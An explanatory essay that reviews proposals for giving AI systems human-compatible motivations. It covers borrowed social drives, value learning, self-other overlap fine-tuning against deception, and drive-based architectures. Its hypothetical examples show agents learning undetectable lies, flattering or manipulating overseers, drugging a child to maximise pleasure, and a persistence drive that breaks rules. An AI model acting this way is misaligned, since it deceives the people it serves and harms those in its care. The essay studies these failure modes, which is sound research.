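An agent can serve someone's goals without sharing them, as a vet looks after cats without wanting to catch mice. Suppose Ruth buys a robot nanny for her daughter. If it had all of Ruth's goals, it would want coffee in the morning and would want the girl to love it best. Ruth would rather have a nanny that wanted the girl to be safe and happy and wanted little for itself.

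The nanny still needs some goal that makes it act on what is good for the girl. In Ruth, that goal probably grew largely out of social drives. Byrnes describes two ways to give a machine such a goal. Designers could choose the goal and try to build it in directly. Or they could give the machine edited versions of the drives that lead people to care about each other, and let it acquire its goals through experience. They would then have to trust their understanding of the process, because they wouldn't know in advance exactly what the machine would want. Byrnes thinks researchers should explore both approaches, since nobody knows whether either will work and one machine could combine them.

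### The case for borrowing social drives

Byrnes imagines that someone has built a machine that learns the way the human cortex does and asks him what reward function to give it. Human social drives are an obvious place to look, because they have led some very capable planners to be kind. He adds that we are in trouble whatever we build if humans can't bring about a good future, and that if they can, machines similar enough to humans probably can too.

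This argument is better evidence that a kind machine is possible than that one is likely. Human drives have also produced torturers, and a machine wouldn't grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed. Byrnes therefore treats human drives as a starting point and expects designers to change them.

One change would be to remove spite. In the simple formula for social reward, $r = a f p$, $f$ is negative for an enemy, so an enemy's suffering is rewarding. A designer could keep $f$ positive for everyone. The nanny could still stop a bully, because it would care about the child he was hurting. But Byrnes worries that removing spite might have side effects. On his account, people read a feeling partly by briefly having it themselves, so a machine that couldn't feel spite might misread spiteful people. A sense of fairness might also grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, so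 removing jealousy could remove the sense of fairness too.

A child responds to kindness partly because of the drives she was born with, so raising a machine in a loving family, as some people suggest, may not give it human-compatible goals. Byrnes notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that in many accounts the animal maimed someone. A paperclip maximiser raised this way would still want paperclips. Upbringing also matters, and Byrnes points to the terrible effects on children who grow up with almost no human care.

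Marblestone's essay in Asterisk argues more broadly for learning from the brain. He divides AI research into the design of networks, their learning rules and the signals they learn from, and thinks researchers have neglected the last of these. Such signals can be elaborate. A songbird's reward, for example, depends on a comparison inside its own brain and on who is listening. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without changing it.

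Marblestone wants researchers to compare the circuits of related species with different social instincts, and to imitate the way a brain teaches itself rather than copy the whole brain. He warns that even a perfect understanding of these circuits might not carry over to a superintelligence. That understanding might also be of little use for AI safety if language models reach general intelligence without any such design.

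### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

*Reward Function Design* gives a more technical reason to study social drives. In it, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or on the state of the world. He thinks nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, and that they teach agents to avoid getting caught.

Suppose the nanny saves itself some trouble, worth 3, by telling Ruth that it has checked on her sleeping daughter when it hasn't. If Ruth finds out, it loses 10. When she finds out half the time, lying is worth 3 − 5, or −2, and the nanny learns to tell the truth. But if it discovers a kind of lie that she catches only 10% of the time, that lie is worth 3 − 1, or 2. The punishment meant to make the nanny honest then trains it to tell lies that Ruth is unlikely to catch.

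Human social rewards depend on thoughts as well. Ruth can feel ashamed of a lie just by imagining how it would look to a friend. Byrnes illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him a series of deals that nobody will ever find out about. On the first day, he can put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, he can destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would take the first deal and refuse the last, no matter how many he had already accepted. By contrast, he expects an agent with a behaviorist reward to learn from each undetected offence that such offences are a good idea.

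To give a machine rewards like ours, designers would have to find its thoughts about people among millions of learned patterns. Byrnes leans towards doing this with interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out what parts of a network represent. The designers would also need a detailed account of human emotions to know what to look for, and he doesn't think anyone has one.

Even then, designers would have to decide how long the machine should keep learning from its rewards, and Byrnes has no neat solution to this problem. If it never stops, its goals may come to fit the mistakes in the reward function as well as what the designers intended. If it stops early, its goals will depend heavily on its early experience, and it may apply them badly in new situations.

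### When sympathy is too strong

A drive that rewards an agent for other people's pleasure gives it a reason to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, or even replace humans with something that could feel more pleasure. He thinks the desire for approval and the pride that grows out of it restrain sympathy in humans.

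He argues that some balance between them should work, because strong enough sympathy would overwhelm everything else and weak enough sympathy would do nothing, which should leave a useful range in between. To see how this might fail, suppose the nanny multiplies the girl's pleasure by a sympathy setting $s$. Playing a game gives the girl 2 units of pleasure and takes the nanny 0.5 units of effort, so the nanny plays if $2s$ is more than 0.5, or $s$ is above 0.25. A drug would give the girl 10 units, but the nanny would lose 6 in pride, so it drugs her only if $s$ is above 0.6. At any setting between 0.25 and 0.6, the nanny plays with the girl and doesn't drug her, which is what Ruth wants.

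Suppose the nanny gets cleverer and invents a drug that gives the girl 100 units. If the loss of pride is still 6, it will use the drug at any setting above 0.06. Any setting that makes it play games now also makes it drug her. The argument for a safe range therefore works only if the nanny's objection to drugging her grows with its ability to do so, or if the objection is a rule that no amount of pleasure can outweigh.

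A machine that wanted both to follow society's norms and to maximise pleasure might also get round its scruples slowly, by shifting the norms until drugging people seemed normal. Byrnes answers that a machine with enough foresight to do this would also notice where it was heading, and that its scruples could count against the whole plan. He thinks the problem is real but doesn't mean that the approach must fail.

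### When nobody can disapprove

The nanny could earn Ruth's approval by being honest or by seeming honest. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn, because how someone comes across immediately affects the other person's reaction. A machine with far more power than Ruth could also alter her brain so that she adored it.

Byrnes uses his own honesty to test how serious this problem is. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to think of lies that nobody could detect, and imagining getting caught would then no longer deter it. Yet Byrnes dreads getting caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone. He also doesn't much mind annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. This suggests to him that he cares about being honest and correct, not only about what others think.

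Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble despite having great power for 30 years. But Lee still depended on millions of other people, and a superintelligence might not depend on anyone. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but won't do so automatically.

He therefore doesn't want to rely mainly on a machine's desire to please particular people. He would prefer its pride in honesty to grow out of a dislike of confusion, as he thinks his own did. The result would be a rather disagreeable adviser that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tells people what it finds whether or not they want to hear it, and leaves the decisions to them. This is his favourite of the plans he knows, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail, partly because people might not believe the adviser.

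### Who counts

Sympathy and approval also need to respond to the right beings. On Byrnes's account, the inborn detectors for other people respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. What people come to care about also depends on experience. For example, someone may think of bees as little machines until her friends start to worry about them.

A machine's concern might cover too little, leaving it as indifferent to Ruth's daughter as most people are to bacteria. It might also cover too much, so that the machine spends the grocery money on the comfort of her teddy bears. Humans may once have made the second mistake. In ancient Mesopotamia, people fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. Byrnes speculates that realistic images still triggered social drives in adults at the time because people weren't used to them.

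He would tune a machine to care about people but not animals, and expects animals to benefit because most people want them treated well, at least when that requires no sacrifice. This will worry anyone who thinks people treat animals badly, because the machine would have no sympathy for animals that could lead it to question how its owners treat them.

### Serving people without sharing their drives

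The main alternative is for a machine to learn what people value and act on that. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin attributes this approach to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set it out in 2019. A machine nanny of this kind might notice that Ruth gets up to check on even a slight fever, and infer that she would want to be woken for one. It wouldn't have to feel worried itself. A machine working for the public could learn what many people value and promote some combination of it.

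This machine's final goal would be to promote whatever people value, and it would learn the details from observation. The machine therefore seems to need good information about human motives, such as hunger, affection and the love of hockey, rather than those motives themselves.

Getting that information is hard, because people don't always choose what they value most. In Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the standard model of this makes the probability of a choice $c$ depend on its expected utility:

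$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake. Suppose Ruth chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time. The model fits if β is 1, coffee has a utility of 1 and tea has a utility of 0. It fits equally well if β and the utility of coffee are both −1 and tea stays at 0, in which case Ruth dislikes coffee and tends to choose whatever she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that a machine can't reliably rule out such absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones.

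A human nanny would never consider that Ruth might be pursuing what she hates, perhaps because the nanny assumes that Ruth is roughly like herself. Similar machinery can therefore help one agent understand another, but it isn't the only thing that can. Language models have never tasted coffee, yet they have learned from text that people who keep ordering it generally like it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, rather than aim at people's preferences, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. Preferences change, conflict with each other and depend on context, and people often construct them on the spot from deeper reasons and values. A nanny that followed the standards of its role wouldn't give the girl sweets whenever she preferred them to dinner, or help Ruth read her teenage daughter's diary just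 because Ruth wanted to.

Developers can use a written standard, like the character descriptions some of them write for language models, to ask for traits that no human drive would easily produce, such as having no wish for praise or being content to be switched off. They can also leave out jealousy without having to find the circuit for it.

However, a machine that understands a standard may not care about it. Training is supposed to make it care, but if raters can reward only what looks good to them, the nanny may learn to look good. Byrnes thinks a machine motivated by people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval would try to change their minds by any available means. Even a machine that sincerely wanted to be helpful might let Ruth believe something false, because few people think of a helpful friend as someone who keeps arguing.

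These are good objections to training on approval, but they don't show that human-like machinery is necessary. The desire for approval is one of the human drives he hopes to borrow, and it creates the same temptations. Both approaches need a way to make a machine care about the truth even when the truth is unwelcome.

### Which human values to learn

A machine that sets out to learn what people value also has to know where to look. Butlin points out that people value things in several different ways, which can conflict. Ruth's attitude to coffee shows how:

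| Way of valuing something | What it might look like in Ruth |
|---|---|
| Choices | She orders a third cup |
| Attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good | She thinks she should drink less |
| Learned values in the brain | The smell of a café has a high value estimate |
| Innate dispositions | Warmth and sweetness are rewarding to her |

Butlin proposes choosing between these kinds of value by asking whether a life that scored highly on a measure based on each one would be good for the person living it. He borrows a list of goods, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, from philosophers who think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. He also uses Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many philosophers think life in the machine would not be good,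 so a measure that gives it a high score is suspect.

Human reward functions look promising at first. Butlin describes a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat some things as valuable when she learns. It would be her most fundamental set of values, since she learned to value ice cream, books and particular friends because of it. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, little injury and, if social rewards require real relationships, good friends. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some researchers think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

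Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt. The first concerns where the theory draws the boundary of the agent. If rewards come from outside the agent, as Sutton and Barto hold, then the agent is something like a little person inside the head, and a wire in the brain could give it an excellent life. The second concerns pleasure. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, the Experience Machine would score very highly, although it might not if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward. Third, Butlin doubts that each human has a single reward function. People seem to learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice.

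The worries about brain stimulation and the Experience Machine raise much the same problem as unchecked sympathy. A machine that learned Ruth's reward function and maximised it for her might put her in the tank, even though it had no sympathy and was doing what its designers asked. The doubt about whether people have a single reward function is also a problem for anyone who wants to copy human machinery, because they would have to decide which systems to copy and how to resolve conflicts between the copies.

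If Butlin's doubts are justified, a designer should probably not aim at reward alone. Ruth's belief that she drinks too much coffee gives the nanny information that her reward system doesn't. But her beliefs can be wrong too, and a nanny that always followed them would be tiresome.

### Whether sharing the machinery is enough

Humans share roughly the same motivational architecture, but there are some people a parent wouldn't trust with a child, most obviously those with psychopathic traits. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) cites studies comparing how the brain responds to one's own pain and to other people's. These responses overlap less in people with psychopathic traits, who are also more likely to deceive and manipulate others.

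This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the smaller overlap makes people dishonest. It also doesn't show whether these people lack the machinery for empathy or have it and seldom use it. The difference would matter to a designer, who would have to add the machinery in the first case but in the second would have to give the agent a reason to use what it already has.

People at the other extreme, who give a kidney to a stranger, may not need any special machinery. Suppose two sisters both value a stranger's recovery, and both rate the burden of the operation at 5. If one sister rates the recovery at 4 and the other rates it at 6, only the second will donate. A modest difference in the strength of one motive can decide whether someone does something that most people never consider.

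Byrnes believes that people differ largely because their innate drives differ in strength. If so, giving a machine the human set of drives would do little to ensure human-compatible goals. Designers would also have to get the strengths right, and they couldn't copy them from an average person if the machine was going to have far more power than an average person.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

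The research on empathy inspired self-other overlap fine-tuning, which trains a language model to process statements about others more like statements about itself. The intuition is that deceiving someone requires distinguishing what one believes from what one wants the other person to believe. If a model represented the other person as itself, deceiving that person would mean deceiving itself.

The researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else. They measure how much its internal activity differs between the two, then adjust its weights to reduce the difference. The model gets no reward for honest answers during this training.

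*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deceptive responses from a small language model, Mistral 7B, fell from 95.2% to 15.9% after fine-tuning, with no observed loss in general performance. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning agents also became less deceptive. The researchers fine-tuned each of three language models from five random starting points and tested every resulting model on 250 examples. The fine-tuning took only about 65 minutes in total.

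This is a large effect, and it is encouraging that the training didn't target honest answers directly. But the test examples were versions of one text scenario, and a model that stops lying in one kind of story may still lie elsewhere. The results also don't show that the model cares about anyone, since it may just have become worse at keeping track of who knows what.

That could be a drawback in a nanny. Ruth's daughter might be allergic to peanuts, afraid of the dark and unaware that her hamster has died. A nanny has to keep these facts about her separate from its own situation to look after her well. Human empathy seems to depend on a similar distinction, since in Byrnes's account a signal marks the pleasure as someone else's. Ideally, a machine would treat the girl's interests like its own while remembering that her beliefs and needs are different. The experiments didn't test whether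 the method can produce such a machine.

### Giving a machine needs of its own

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) also proposes artificial drives modelled on the way bodies regulate themselves. It replaces bodily needs with needs that arise in conversation, such as reducing uncertainty, being competent, staying on good terms with the user and keeping within ethical limits. Each need has a target range, much like a set point in the homeostatic formula, so the agent has no reason to care for someone endlessly, and it can choose to stay silent.

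Their design would score each possible action $a$ by how well it serves each goal $i$:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the goal, the $C$ terms are the $p_i$ considerations in favour of the action, and the $D$ terms are objections to it. An objection of 1 reduces the score for that goal to 0, and Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections to work almost like a veto.

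But the formula adds up weighted scores for each goal, so an objection under one goal doesn't block an action that does well on another. Suppose a lonely man asks the agent whether his estranged son will call. Care for the user has a weight of 3 and ethical limits a weight of 1. A comforting lie scores 0.9 for care and 0 for ethics, for a total of 2.7. An honest answer scores 0.5 for care and 1 for ethics, for a total of 2.5, so the agent lies. Designers could prevent this by counting the objection to lying under every goal. Mikeda and Goertzel present the architecture as a proposal and report no experiments, so nobody knows how often such problems would arise.

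Drives can also come from a user's instructions. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to turn a request into formulas that a robot tries to reduce to 0. If someone wants a red apple on the right of the table, where the position $x$ is above 0.5, the drive is

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - x)$$

The robot has a need, similar to hunger, for the apple to move right, and the need lasts until the apple gets there. This goal is human-compatible, at least in this case, and the only thing it takes from human drives is the general idea of a need.

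Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 15 vague requests for each of three tasks. The system did much better when it could ask the user questions before choosing its drives, but it still failed in 6 of 15 attempts to produce drives for stacking cylinders by size. Vague descriptions often led to different drives when the researchers ran the system again, which could be a sign that it should ask another question. In a separate test, a robot usually put a cylinder in a box, or pressed a button when the cylinder was out of reach, within three or four steps.

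The apple formula also shows how easily an unintended outcome can satisfy a drive. The simplified version above would be satisfied if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge of the table. The researchers tested only tabletop tasks, in which nobody's interests conflicted and a mistake did very little harm.

A more radical proposal is to make a machine's motives depend on what keeps it going. One might hope that a machine with something to lose would understand what that is like for people. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes an adaptive drive that determines whether an agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, while a language model is used to choose how. He tested a tiny version of the drive in a simulated dish with food in it. A controller with at most twenty adjustable numbers helped steer a body around the dish, and its internal clock ran twenty times more slowly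 near the food. When its time ran out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food.

In the first version of the dish, a separate guidance signal pushed the body towards the food. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to improve on this by using their sensors, but they came to push steadily backwards, which happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area. When he made the guidance signal out of date, the controllers started using their sensors, and the body spent between 68% and 86% of its time near the food, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push. When he then swapped left and right in the food sensor, the time near the food fell below 1% for controllers that could no longer change, but recovered to above 40.5% for those that still could.

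Persistence alone can therefore produce useful behaviour, but it can also produce behaviour the designer never intended. Shkolnikov notes that such a system could adapt by breaking a rule if that helped it persist. He didn't test this possibility, connect the drive to a language model, or test the safeguards he proposes. Each result comes from three independent runs.

Nothing in the dish gave a controller a reason to care about another controller. A nanny with needs of its own would have a reason to look after itself, and it would look after Ruth's daughter for as long as that helped it meet those needs. Ruth needs it to care about the girl even when doing so doesn't help it, and hunger doesn't produce that kind of care in humans either.
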